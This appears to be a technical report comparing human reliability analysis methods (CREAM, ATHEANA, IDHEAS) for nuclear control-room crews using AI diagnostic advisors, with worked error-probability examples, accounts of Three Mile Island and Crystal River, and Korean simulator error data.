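| Training | High experience (+) | High experience (+) | High experience (+) | Limited experience (0) |
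| Crew collaboration | Efficient (0) | Efficient (0) | Inefficient (0) | Efficient (0) |
| Improving / reducing | 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Control mode | Tactical | Strategic | Tactical | Opportunistic |

A helpful advisor can therefore change the control mode, though the interface rating probably can't do it alone. That rating brings the count to three, close to the border between modes, and the minutes saved bring it to four. The change in mode lowers the top of the probability range from 0.1 to 0.01, but the two ranges overlap, so an HEP of 0.005 would be consistent with either mode.

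Some effects of the advisor don't change the count because they move a condition from one neutral level to another. If the advisor reduces the crew's work, the number of goals drops from matching capacity to fewer than capacity. If operators stop checking each other's readings because the advisor seems to have done it for them, collaboration might drop from efficient to inefficient.

### A supportive advisor that is wrong this time

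In the last two columns, the tube has ruptured in generator B, but the advisor confidently identifies generator A. Apart from the bad support system, a crew that accepts this diagnosis works under favorable conditions. It has a familiar procedure and isn't rushed, so its control mode is tactical.

The crew that notices the radiation reading on generator B has a harder job because it must decide which source to believe while the generator fills, and neither its procedure nor its training covers readings that conflict with the advisor's output. CREAM puts this crew in opportunistic control, where the range of HEPs is higher than for the crew that is about to isolate the wrong generator.

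An analyst could dispute these ratings. Available time might be rated worse for the first crew, since the leak continues while they work on the wrong generator. But the ordering is hard to change, because the CPCs mostly describe how difficult the work is, and it is easy to follow a wrong answer presented with confidence.

There is also a problem of timing. An analyst preparing a PRA has to rate the interface before anyone knows whether the advice will be right. If the advisor is usually right, "supportive" is the natural choice, and the crew comes out in strategic control. Suppose that the advisor is right in 91 accidents out of 100, and that the HEP is 0.001 with right advice and 0.3 with wrong advice (all invented numbers). The overall HEP is

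0.91 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.3 ≈ 0.028.

The failure probability of 0.028 is nearly three times the top of the strategic range, and wrong advice accounts for about 97% of it. A compromise rating of "adequate" would give tactical control, whose range includes 0.028, but it would not describe the operator's situation under either right or wrong advice. The analyst therefore needs a set of ratings for each case, which requires a model that separates right advice from wrong.

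The Halden experiment included a case with a similar difficulty, in which an indicator showed that a relief valve had closed when it was still leaking. The CREAM team marked down only one condition, available time, and estimated an HEP of roughly 0.2. No crew dealt with the valve within the five minutes allowed.

### Control that depends on the advisor

A crew following good advice from an operator support system can appear to have tactical control because it takes sensible steps in a sensible order. But the crew might not know what to do next if the system's screen went blank.

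Analysts using basic CREAM can't detect this dependence because they infer the control mode from the conditions without observing what people do. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton and colleagues observed teams running a simulated energy distribution system. They could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the four modes, which differ in how far ahead people plan and how much they react to events. Teams also tended to move between neighbouring modes.

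By that standard, the dependent crew has tactical control only together with the advisor. The advisor does the planning, and the crew reacts to whatever is most prominent on the screen, which is close to Hollnagel's description of opportunistic control. A simulator study could test for this by switching the advisor off partway through an accident. A crew with tactical control of its own should slow down but keep working from the procedure. Until someone runs that test, it would be unsafe to treat smooth performance with the advisor as evidence of how the crew would manage without it.

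### The extended method and the interface rating

In extended CREAM, the analyst divides the job into steps and labels each with one of 15 cognitive activities, such as "diagnose", "verify" or "execute". Each activity draws on one or two of four functions: observation, interpretation, planning and execution. The analyst picks the most credible failure for the step from a list of 13, each with a nominal probability. These are the values that Zhang, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Extended cognitive reliability and error analysis method for advanced control rooms*, take from Hollnagel:

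| Function | Failure types and nominal probabilities |
|---|---|
| Observation | Wrong object 0.001; wrong identification 0.07; observation not made 0.07 |
| Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis 0.2; decision error 0.01; delayed interpretation 0.01 |
| Planning | Priority error 0.01; inadequate plan 0.01 |
| Execution | Wrong type of action 0.003; wrong time 0.003; wrong object 0.0005; wrong sequence 0.003; missed action 0.03 |

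The analyst then multiplies the nominal probability by a weight for each of the nine conditions. The weights depend on the function. The table gives the best and worst weight for the conditions that matter most here:

| Condition | Observation | Interpretation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and support | 0.5 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Procedures | 0.8 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 to 2 |
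| Simultaneous goals | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Available time | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Training | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 to 2 |

CREAM gives the rating for interface and operational support a weight of 1 for interpretation at every level, so the rating doesn't change the probability of a faulty diagnosis, however good or bad the diagnosis system is. This was somewhat reasonable when support meant legible displays, but it makes very little sense for a system whose whole purpose is interpretation.

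Applying the weights to the four tube-rupture crews gives these probabilities of a faulty diagnosis:

- no advisor: 0.2 × 0.5 (training) = 0.1
- right advice: 0.2 × 0.5 (training) × 0.5 (time) = 0.05
- wrong advice, accepted: 0.2 × 0.5 (training) × 0.5 (time) = 0.05
- wrong advice, doubted: 0.2 × 2 (goals) × 5 (time) = 2, which the analyst cuts to 1

A crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis gets the same human error probability (HEP) as a crew with a correct one, and a crew that questions the wrong diagnosis gets an HEP of 1.0.

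The Halden results show the same gap in a real analysis. The CREAM team rated two actions, cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, the same except for a better interface rating on the second. The better rating halved the observation and execution terms. Interpretation stayed at 0.005 and planning at 0.0025, so the total HEP fell only from 0.0139 to 0.0107.

Bedford and Bayley found that, between the best and worst contexts, the weights can change the probability of an execution error by a factor of 93,750, but that of an interpretation error by only 2,400. They therefore suggested looking for further conditions that distinguish good settings for interpretation from bad ones. The reliability of advice is an obvious candidate.

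Bedford and Bayley also found that the two versions of CREAM often disagree. All 13 failure probabilities from the extended method fell within the basic method's range in fewer than 1% of the combinations. Averaged over all the combinations, about 70% of the individual values fell within that range. They therefore recommended treating the versions as two separate methods, so an analyst can't safely use basic CREAM to decide which advisor-supported actions to skip.

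### CREAM and IDHEAS on the same diagnosis

Chen, Li and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Two Cognition-driven Human Reliability Analysis Processes*, compared CREAM with an early version of IDHEAS that had 14 crew failure modes, each with a decision tree. IDHEAS was unfinished, so they compared the steps of the analysis rather than the resulting HEPs.

A CREAM analyst picks the most credible failure for each step, while an IDHEAS analyst has to consider all the relevant ones. This difference matters a lot for the wrong diagnosis. If a crew could either miss generator B's radiation reading or explain it away, the CREAM analyst would have to choose between "observation not made" and "faulty diagnosis" unless the two were separate steps. The IDHEAS analyst would keep both, but Chen and colleagues note that the analyst then has to work out how the failures depend on each other.

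The CREAM team at Halden added up the probabilities for all four functions instead of selecting one, arguing that using a single failure type would make the HEPs too optimistic.

Chen and colleagues called CREAM's 15 cognitive activities a "white elephant", since an IDHEAS analyst can identify failures without them. But choosing an activity is useful when assessing an operator who works with an AI advisor, because the choice determines which failures the analyst considers. If the activity is "diagnose", these include faulty diagnosis. If it is "verify", the operator still has to interpret the evidence. If it is "observe", the analysis omits interpretation failures, including faulty diagnosis and its nominal probability of 0.2. An IDHEAS analyst can also omit interpretation, but a CREAM analyst has to record the choice, so a reviewer can challenge it.

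CREAM and IDHEAS also treat teamwork differently. CREAM has no function for teamwork and includes crew collaboration among its nine performance conditions. If a crew failed to cross-check the advisor, the failure would adjust the probability of some other error in CREAM, whereas in IDHEAS it would be a failure of the function the crew was performing.

### Later versions of the method

The French nuclear safety body IRSN, Fauchille and Roisin's institute, tried CREAM on about ten human failure events already assessed with other methods and got results of the same order of magnitude. IRSN then used CREAM for about thirty events in which operators have to stop a hydrogen leak. The HEP was 1 where operators clearly had too little time and ranged from 0.0012 to 0.48 in the other cases.

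In the paper's fictional example, an operator has 20 minutes to isolate a leak, with alarms going off and too much to do. The nominal probability of a missed action is 0.03. Bad working conditions and too many goals each double it, and good procedures multiply it by 0.8. The result is 0.096, which the paper reports as 0.09.

IRSN made two changes that would also help in assessing an operator support system. Its analysts kept rating the same conditions differently because the levels were too vague, so IRSN wrote a guide with default ratings and required analysts to justify any departure from them. They also rated conditions separately for the control room and the field operator, since the control room could be calm while the field operator was standing in smoke. Rating conditions separately for right and wrong advice from the support system would extend the same idea.

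Other researchers have tried to make the boundaries between levels less sharp. In a fuzzy version of CREAM, a condition can be partly "adequate" and partly "supportive". In a Bayesian network, the analyst gives each level a probability and gets a probability for each control mode. *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* combines the two methods, starting from scores of +1, 0 and −1 for the nine conditions. *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN* applies a Bayesian network to a petrochemical control room.

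A network could represent an advisor that is supportive 91% of the time and inappropriate the other 9%. It would still need links from wrong advice to the crew's goals and available time, because those conditions change together. If it treated them as independent, most of the situations it averaged over would never occur.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the extended method for advanced control rooms. They kept Hollnagel's nominal values and weights, including the flat interface weight for interpretation, and added expert judgments of how the conditions influence one another and how much each matters for each function. They tested their version on a cold start-up of a reactor, which is mostly checking and execution. They concluded that it calculates HEPs more effectively than basic CREAM, but agreement or disagreement with basic CREAM is weak evidence of how often crews actually fail.

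Recent work has largely studied AI as a tool for detecting and analyzing human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2025) names CREAM among the standard techniques and assesses AI as a way to detect errors in real time, estimate the operator's state and assist the analyst. AI that contributes to an error would need separate treatment.

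### Where the numbers come from

Fauchille and Roisin trace CREAM's basic probabilities to commonly used reference works, and Bedford and Bayley point out that Hollnagel offered the values as plausible rather than definitive. Chen and colleagues' complaint that the probabilities come "from nowhere" is therefore a little harsh. However, neither account supplies data on digital control rooms or on operators with an AI advisor.

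Some of the values differ between publications. For an observation not made, Zhang and colleagues give 0.07, with a lower bound of 0.02 and an upper bound of 0.017, so the upper bound is below both the lower bound and the value itself. The Halden team used 0.007. For a missed action, Zhang and colleagues and the IRSN analysts use 0.03, but *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), the summary of the Halden work, gives 0.003. *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach* gives 0.0005 for the same failure type but then calculates with 0.03, which is 60 times higher. The error from copying the wrong figure could easily outweigh any plausible benefit of an advisor.

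The NRC's other criticism is that the results vary too little. Of the 116 weights in the extended method, 62 equal 1, and at Halden the HEPs for the tube-rupture actions were all within 0.04 of each other, except for the action with the misleading valve indicator. The team had identified several difficulties for the crews in a preliminary study but struggled to express them as CPCs. The NRC did credit CREAM with anticipating the types of error that crews made. This suggests that analysts could use its failure types as prompts and get the probabilities from another source.

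In a 2012 disclaimer in *CREAM*, Hollnagel goes further than the critics and calls the method obsolete. He objects that it focuses on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, that it supports the idea of "error", and that it examines only one component of the system, the human. The last objection is the most serious for a diagnosis that a crew and an advisor reach together, since even a perfect set of ratings would describe only the crew's part of the work.

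## Misleading indications and error-forcing contexts

A crew can make a serious error under working conditions that a CREAM analyst would rate as good. The NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to find situations where this is likely. According to the NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007), highly trained people with detailed procedures cause severe accidents when the situation is unfamiliar, when their training and procedures don't fit it, and sometimes when an instrument misleads them. They rarely cause one by skipping a step or overlooking a meter. One of the guide's examples is the Air Florida crash in Washington, D.C. Ice on a pressure probe made the engines' thrust look higher than it was, and the pilots didn't add power during the initial climb.

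The full method is in the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000). The 2007 guide simplifies it and adds a newer way of estimating probabilities. In both, an unsafe action is something operators wrongly do, or fail to do, that leaves the plant less safe. Different unsafe actions can cause the same human failure event. For example, an operator can stop a needed pump by turning its switch to "off" or by pulling the switch into a locked position. An automatic signal can restart the pump only if the switch was turned to "off".

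### The valve indicator at Three Mile Island

The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, an appendix to the 2000 report, applies the method to the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. At 04:00 on March 28, 1979, the plant lost its main feedwater while running at 97% power, and the reactor shut down. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened on the pressurizer, a tank that holds a bubble of steam and controls reactor coolant pressure. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it.

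The control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it displayed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The high temperature in the pipe downstream suggested that the valve was open, but the operators discounted it because they knew the valve leaked.

The false indication was only one part of the error-forcing context. Operators had learned that the water level in the pressurizer falls when the reactor loses coolant through a small leak, but with the leak at the relief valve, the level rose. The operators came from the Navy's nuclear program, where a major worry was "going solid", in which the steam bubble disappears and the crew may lose control of the pressure. The plant's procedures also set a limit of 400 inches, and the level had reached 363 inches and was still rising.

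At 04:05, the operators cut emergency injection almost to zero. If the reactor had been overfilling, this would have been a reasonable thing to do. The NRC classifies it as an error of commission that came from a mistaken assessment of the situation, which in IDHEAS terms is a failure of understanding. More evidence of the leak kept arriving:

| Time | Evidence | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
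| 04:14 to 04:20 | A safety disk burst on the tank that collects the valve's discharge | Noticed the tank's pressure drop but didn't diagnose the leak |
| From 04:25 | High temperature in the discharge pipe | Twice put it down to heat left over from the valve's first opening |
| 04:38 | Sump pumps running in the containment building | Turned the pumps off |
| After 04:40 | Low boron and a rising neutron count, signs that the core was drying out | Didn't recognize the significance |
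| 05:14 and 05:41 | Heavy vibration in the reactor coolant pumps | Shut the pumps down |

The operators also dismissed very high temperature readings from the core as instrument faults. The readings were correct, but they conflicted with the operators' understanding of the plant, which was consistent with the false valve position they had believed earlier. They closed a backup valve at 06:22, which stopped the leak, but didn't start restoring injection until 07:20. The NRC names the involvement of outsiders, who eventually worked out the right response, as the most positive influence on the event.

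A similar event happened at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida in December 1991. A spray valve that lowers the coolant pressure stuck partly open while its lights showed it closed. The crew assumed the reactor was cooling down and took the falling pressure and the valve lights as confirmation. They bypassed the automatic safety systems for six minutes, against procedure. The pressure recovered only after a supervisor suggested closing another valve in the spray line. The shift briefing had covered trouble with the spray valve's position indicator, so a warning about an instrument doesn't always keep a crew from relying on it.

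Investigators study events like these because the outcomes were bad, so the events can't show how often misled crews recover. The Halden crews with the misleading valve indicator are better evidence. All of them missed the five-minute limit, though some might still have found the leak with more time.

### Searching for deviations

An ATHEANA analyst first describes the nominal scenario, the accident as the PRA assumes it will unfold. In this scenario, the instruments work, equipment fails completely and at once, and every crew behaves much the same. The analyst then looks for weak points, such as an ambiguous procedure step, a habit the crews share, or a type of accident they practice so often that they may diagnose it when it hasn't happened.

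Some weak points are informal rules. The NRC lists examples that operators pick up from training, including "Believe your indications" and the idea that instruments are very reliable. It classes others as "folklore", such as the belief that indications are independent of each other. This belief is usually harmless but becomes dangerous when several displays depend on one sensor.

Next comes the search for deviations, plausible ways in which the accident could unfold differently and make those weak points matter. The analyst goes through a list of guide words borrowed from the chemical industry. These are a few of them, with possible uses in a tube rupture:

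- **No:** a radiation monitor doesn't respond.
- **Less:** the leak is small, so the water level rises slowly.
- **Late:** the crew gets the water sample after it has already chosen a generator.
- **As well as:** an unrelated fault sets off more alarms.

A second list describes situations that are hard for people to understand. In a "garden path" problem, strong but wrong early evidence makes the accident look simple, and the true symptoms appear after the crew has started to act. The list also includes false indications that, combined with genuine ones, resemble a situation the crew expects.

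The search can produce far too many deviations. Analysts keep those that would strongly push a crew toward the error, are hard to recover from, and are likely enough to affect the risk, and they merge similar ones. In a master's thesis comparing three HRA methods, Dawson (2007) singled out this search as what sets ATHEANA apart from most methods, which concentrate on the nominal case.

ATHEANA uses its central term, "error-forcing context," loosely. In 1999, an NRC advisory committee pointed out that the method defines an error-forcing context as one in which error is likely, but a later chapter allows one "so noncompelling that there is no increased likelihood" of the unsafe action. The formula in the user's guide also labels every context as error-forcing, even the nominal one. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but an analyst who calls an AI advisor an error-forcing context should have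 some reason to think it makes the error more likely.

### Why the method suits errors of commission

ATHEANA narrows the wide field of possible wrong actions in two ways.

The analyst starts with the plant functions that the operators can affect. A needed pump might fail to run because an operator stopped it, diverted its flow or disabled its automatic start. For an accident that overcools the reactor, the guide's list includes isolating the wrong steam generator, the same error of commission as in the tube-rupture example.

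The analyst looks for reasons a crew might take the wrong action. People omit steps because of distraction or lack of time, but a crew that stops emergency coolant injection normally thinks it should. The analyst can start from that action and work backward to conditions that would make it look right, such as a rising water level and an indication that a valve is closed. Rating general factors such as stress or lighting would not identify these conditions.

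In 2007, the NRC recommended searching for errors of commission as part of ATHEANA, but acknowledged that analysts had not used the method enough to show that every analysis needs this search.

### Estimating the probability

The analyst needs the probability of each context and the probability of each unsafe action in that context. For an accident scenario S,

P(human failure event | S) = Σ P(context | S) × P(unsafe action | context, S),

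where the sum covers every combination of context and unsafe action. Equipment data can often supply the first probability. The second allows for recovery, meaning the chance that the crew notices its error and corrects it in time. To judge recovery, analysts consider how much time is left, what new cues would appear and how compelling they would be. The guide warns against optimism here, because a strong context makes a first impression hard to break.

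In the guide's worked example, the crew has to cool the core by feed and bleed, which means pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. The accident takes its expected course 90% of the time and a more difficult one 10% of the time. The HEPs are illustrative:

| Unsafe action | Expected course | Difficult course |
|---|---|---|
| Crew never starts feed and bleed (omission) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
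| Crew stops it too early (commission) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.0001) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02. The difficult course contributes slightly more than half of this, although it is one-ninth as likely. It raises the probability of the error of commission by a factor of 100 and that of the omission by a factor of 10.

Three to six experts, including operators and trainers if possible, estimate the HEPs in a meeting. They first share their evidence with a facilitator, then translate it into numbers using a scale on which 0.5 means that the crew is likely to fail, 0.1 that it would fail infrequently, and 0.001 that failure is almost inconceivable. Each expert gives the highest and lowest credible values before the most likely one, since people tend to stay too close to the first number they name. The group then agrees on a distribution.

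This makes ATHEANA more flexible than a table of multipliers but harder to check. Two panels could reach different numbers from the same evidence, and a reviewer would have only the panels' notes to judge them by.

### The same problem in IDHEAS

In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst accounts for misleading instruments mainly through a PIF called information availability and reliability. Only this PIF, scenario familiarity and task complexity have their own tables of base HEPs. The other 17 PIFs only supply weights that adjust an HEP. An analyst can therefore give wrong advice its own HEP by treating it as unreliable information, but can only apply a weight when treating it as a flaw in the human-system interface.

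A PIF rating still does not show which conclusion the information supports. Instruments that disagree at random may leave a crew unsure and slow, while instruments that all wrongly point to generator A may lead it to isolate A quickly. Both sets are unreliable, but the second is much more likely to cause an error of commission. An IDHEAS analyst can record this difference in the first step of the analysis, which describes the scenario and its context, and then define the wrong isolation as a human failure event. Once an analyst has identified that event, the five failure modes can be used to classify it. The NRC's IDHEAS-G report lists the general treatment of errors of commission among the areas that need further research.

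### A failed sensor behind both the display and the advisor

In the earlier hypothetical tube rupture, the crew had trouble because the advisor was wrong, even though the instruments were accurate. A harder hypothetical case starts with a misleading instrument reading.

Steam generator A has had a tiny tube leak for weeks, well within limits, and crews mention it at every shift handover. Then a tube ruptures in steam generator B. The radiation monitor on B's steam line has failed and stays at its normal value, so A's slightly raised reading is the highest on the screen. The AI advisor, which takes its data from the same monitors, displays "steam generator tube rupture, generator A" with a confidence of 0.91. The water level in B is rising, but the crew is still feeding both generators, so the rise does not yet look abnormal.

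The crew seems to have three reasons to isolate A: the leak everyone has been talking about, the radiation display and the advisor. But the display and the advisor both depend on the failed monitor, and the leak is only a reason to expect trouble in A. If the crew isolates A, it will then cool the reactor with steam from the ruptured generator.

In ATHEANA terms, the plant conditions are the failed monitor, the old leak and the feedwater going to both generators. The performance-influencing factors include the handover conversation and the advisor's good record. Recovery depends on evidence that doesn't come from the failed monitor. A field operator could take a reading at generator B's steam line, a chemist could sample the water, or the crew could notice that generator B keeps filling after they cut its feedwater. At Three Mile Island, such evidence was available for two hours.

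Another example with invented numbers shows how much the shared sensor matters. Suppose the monitor has failed in 1% of tube ruptures, and the advisor is wrong 2% of the time when the monitor works and 90% of the time when it has failed.

| Context | Probability | HEP | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor works, advice right | 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Monitor works, advice wrong | 0.0198 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |
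| Monitor failed, advice right | 0.0010 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Monitor failed, advice wrong | 0.0090 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |

The total is about 0.0075, and 60% of it comes from the last row. An analyst who assumed the advisor and the monitor fail independently would put the probability of that row at 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is 45 times too low. The total would then be about 0.0035, less than half the correct value.

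The crew, like the analyst, can mistakenly treat an advisor and the monitor it relies on as independent sources. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, but an advisor that depends heavily on one monitor will usually agree with it whether the monitor is right or wrong.

An advisor could also break this context instead of strengthening it. It has access to levels, flows and pressures as well as radiation, and a model trained on cases with failed sensors might flag B's monitor as inconsistent with the rest. The advisor would then be doing what the outsiders did at Three Mile Island. A developer can test which effect to expect by failing each sensor in turn in a simulator and recording the advice.

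### A wrong indicator, a wrong alarm and a wrong recommendation

These errors leave the operator with different things to check.

| Error | What is wrong | What the operator can still check |
|---|---|---|
| False indicator | One value or position | Other channels, and the effects that the true value should have elsewhere |
| False alarm | The signal that something has crossed a limit | The reading behind the alarm |
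| Missing alarm | Nothing draws attention to a real problem | The reading, if the operator happens to look at it |
| Wrong recommendation | The conclusion drawn from many readings | All the readings, which may be correct |

A false alarm is usually the easiest misleading indication to deal with, because operators know which reading would disprove it. A false indicator takes more thought. At Three Mile Island, no display showed the relief valve's true position, so the operators would have had to infer it from the temperature of the discharge pipe and the pressure in the drain tank.

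When an advisor's recommendation is wrong, the screens may show more correct evidence than when an indicator is false, but using that evidence takes more work. The operator has no second channel to compare with "generator A has ruptured", so they have to redo the work the advisor was supposed to save. An advisor that lists the readings behind its answer makes this easier if the list is accurate. Hildebrandt warns on a web page titled *ATHEANA* that a language model's reasons may be fluent and entirely made up, and that the model may reinforce an operator's wrong first impression.

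Crews also learn which indicators stick and which valves leak, and they work around these faults, sometimes with bad results. But an advisor's mistakes may depend on a combination of conditions, so the crew can't protect itself with a simple rule such as "ignore that meter".

### Can experts foresee an advisor's mistakes?

Hildebrandt argues that ATHEANA's main strength is identifying dangerous scenarios, and that this makes it especially useful for analyzing AI advice. He would have analysts ask which plant conditions could cause wrong advice, how that advice would interact with operators' expectations, and what would make operators follow it. In *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, he recommends using ATHEANA first to find the scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to examine how the crew could fail in them, and finally SPAR-H to calculate the HEPs.

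The order is sensible, because a precise HEP is of little use for a scenario other than the dangerous one. Some of the supporting claims need correcting. Hildebrandt describes ATHEANA as qualitative to semi-quantitative, but analysts who follow the 2007 guide produce a full probability distribution for each HEP. He also calls wrong AI recommendations a new category of error-forcing context, but they fit a description already in the NRC's list of difficult situations, which includes automated systems whose activities "cover up or explain away key evidence".

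Hildebrandt's page *Human Reliability Analysis* proposes new human failure events, such as following incorrect advice and overriding correct advice. Since a PRA defines these events by their effect on the plant, both are better treated as routes to an existing event, the failure to isolate generator B in time. His *Report 5* makes the more useful proposal of adding event tree branches for whether the recommendation is correct and whether the operator follows it. ATHEANA already allows this, since an analyst can combine the contexts into one HEP or give each its own branch. Hildebrandt states that all his numbers are illustrative and that, as of April 2026, no data existed on error rates with AI advice in nuclear operations.

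The main objection to his plan is that ATHEANA depends on what its experts can imagine. The guide says the method can cover many kinds of conditions if the experts have relevant experience. Trainers have watched many crews misread many accidents, but nobody has comparable experience of how a particular machine-learning model fails. The guide also cautions that experts who haven't seen something in twenty years may assume it can't happen. The guide words may not help much either. They describe physical changes, such as a larger leak or a slower rise, and a model can fail on a combination of ordinary readings that none of those words would suggest.

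Experts can mispredict how crews will respond, even crews they have trained. The NRC used ATHEANA to study pressurized thermal shock, in which sudden cooling at high pressure threatens the reactor vessel. In some of the simulator exercises for the study, trainers were surprised by their own crews' responses. One slow, methodical crew reached the relevant procedure steps only after conditions that could damage the vessel had developed, though some members had noticed those conditions fairly early.

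Part of the search need not rely on imagination. A developer could run the advisor through thousands of simulated tube ruptures, with different leak sizes and failed sensors, and give the ATHEANA team every case in which the advice was wrong. The experts would then judge what a crew would do in those cases, which is closer to their expertise, and test the worst cases with real crews. The list would still be incomplete because a simulator can only produce the faults programmed into it. The developer would also have to repeat the runs whenever the model changed.

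## Measured error rates in analog and digital control rooms

An ATHEANA panel estimates how often crews would fail, but researchers can also count crews' errors in a simulator. The largest published set of these counts for a digital control room comes from South Korea, and smaller experiments in Norway, the United States and China provide comparisons.

### What a fair comparison requires

Error rates in analog and digital control rooms can differ for reasons unrelated to their interfaces. A fair comparison needs the same task in both rooms, crews with similar training and a single definition of error. It also needs many opportunities for error, because trained operators seldom err. If no errors occur in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the human error probability (HEP) is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 error-free attempts to show that an HEP is below 0.001.

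Simulations of whole accidents can't provide enough attempts to measure low human error probabilities (HEPs). The Halden tube-rupture experiment had up to 14 crews per action, which was large for a simulator study. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, explains that 14 successes in 14 attempts would be consistent with an HEP of either 0.01 or 0.00001. The experiment gave strong evidence only about difficult actions, with HEPs of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 or more.

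To collect enough data to measure error rates, researchers split accidents into small tasks, such as reading a gauge, which a crew performs hundreds of times in one training session. These rates can miss larger errors, because a crew can read every gauge correctly and still isolate the wrong generator.

Testing analog and digital interfaces on the same simulator also rules out simulator differences as an explanation for the results. *A Comparison Study of Operator Preference and Performance* compared a plant's existing analog turbine controls with two digital replacements on one simulator. Most of the larger datasets come from different simulators.

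### The Korean simulator data

HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) is a framework from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) for counting errors in simulator training. Analysts review video recordings, screen logs and plant data, and divide the crew's work into 22 types of task. Kim, Park and Presley explain in *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* that the procedure's instructions define the tasks. "Check that the valve is closed" is therefore the same task whether the operator looks at a lamp or an icon.

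An operator's departure from a standard, such as the procedure, counts as an error only if it leads to a wrong component operation, a wrong move within the procedures or a wrong communication with someone outside the control room.

The digital data come from 165 training runs between 2017 and 2019, with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of the APR1400, a Korean pressurized water reactor. Of these runs, 37 simulated steam generator tube ruptures (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024, *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*). In 11 of those, the radiation detectors on the steam side had failed.

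KAERI had earlier applied the same framework to simulators of Korean plants from the 1980s, with alarm tiles, knobs and switches. Park and Kim compared the two data sets in *Can we directly apply existing human reliability data*. Crews made 129 errors in 10,768 tasks (1.2%) in the analog rooms and 251 errors in 44,568 tasks (0.56%) in the digital room.

The overall error rate halved, but the totals mix easy tasks with hard ones. The table below covers the tasks in which operators gather information. The counts and intervals are from Park and colleagues, and the last column is from Park and Kim.

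| Task | Digital errors / tasks | Digital HEP, 5% to 95% | Change in median HEP from analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify an alarm | 1 / 1,387 | 0.0001 to 0.0028 | −67% |
| Verify an indicator's state | 19 / 9,572 | 0.0013 to 0.0029 | +300% |
| Combine several readings | 2 / 598 | 0.0010 to 0.0092 | −63% |
| Read a value | 0 / 334 | below 0.0001 to 0.0057 | −82% |
| Compare a parameter with a limit | 1 / 6,930 | below 0.0001 to 0.0006 | −99% |
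| Compare with a curve on a graph | 0 / 256 | below 0.0001 to 0.0075 | −96% |
| Check for abnormal values | 0 / 1,594 | below 0.0001 to 0.0012 | −88% |
| Judge a trend | 4 / 2,121 | 0.0008 to 0.0040 | −89% |

Seven of the eight human error probabilities (HEPs) were lower in the digital rooms. The exception was checking an indicator's state, for example whether a valve is closed, which accounted for 19 of the 27 errors in the digital rooms. Its HEP was four times as high as in the analog rooms (+300% by Park and Kim's formula), though still only about one error in 500 checks. Choi, Kim and Park (2018), in *HRA Data for Performance Shaping Factors Reflecting Digital MCR*, noticed that operators sometimes had trouble finding an indicator that wasn't on the large shared display. That may explain the higher HEP, but the explanation is untested.

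The percentages look more exact than they are because Park and Kim don't give the analog counts with them. If nobody had misread a value in 50 analog readings or in the 334 digital ones, a standard Bayesian estimate would still put the digital median about 85% lower, only because the digital sample is larger. Three of the eight tasks had no digital errors, so some of the apparent improvement could come from sample size.

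The figures for following procedures and giving instructions, which HuREX calls response planning, are more reliable. Park and colleagues list 84 errors in 5,186 analog tasks, or 1.6%. Subtracting the other groups from the digital total leaves 146 errors in about 17,800 tasks, or 0.8%. The most common analog error occurred when a supervisor had to tell an operator to manipulate a component, with 53 errors in 830 attempts.

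Even here, the work may differ slightly. Supervisors in the older rooms asked operators for readings, while Choi and colleagues saw some supervisors in the digital room look up the readings themselves. A supervisor who does this gives no instruction, so there is one less opportunity for error and one less instruction in the count.

Individual procedure tasks are harder to match. For moving from one step to another, the analog data have 4 errors in 71 attempts, a raw rate of 0.056 with a 5% to 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.115. Kim and colleagues give a digital value of 0.022, but this is a base HEP, not a raw error rate. In the two execution tasks that have both figures for digital control rooms, the base HEP is lower than the raw rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. A similar gap would explain most of the difference between 0.022 and 0.056.

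### Soft controls and screen navigation

Execution errors were far more common than reading errors in the Korean digital room, at 2% of tasks against 0.12%. Park and colleagues' counts show what kind they were:

| Execution task | Errors / tasks | Of these, omissions | Digital HEP, 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple switching, such as closing a valve | 37 / 2,762 | 34 | 0.010 to 0.017 |
| Setting a control to a value | 4 / 87 | 4 | 0.019 to 0.095 |
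| Continuous adjustment, such as cooling the reactor | 29 / 556 | 20 | 0.038 to 0.069 |
| Notifying people outside the control room | 7 / 366 | 7 | 0.010 to 0.034 |

In 65 of the 77 cases, the operator left something out. Operating the wrong valve, the error that soft controls seem to make easy, was rare. At most three of the 2,762 simple switching tasks involved a wrong device or a wrong direction.

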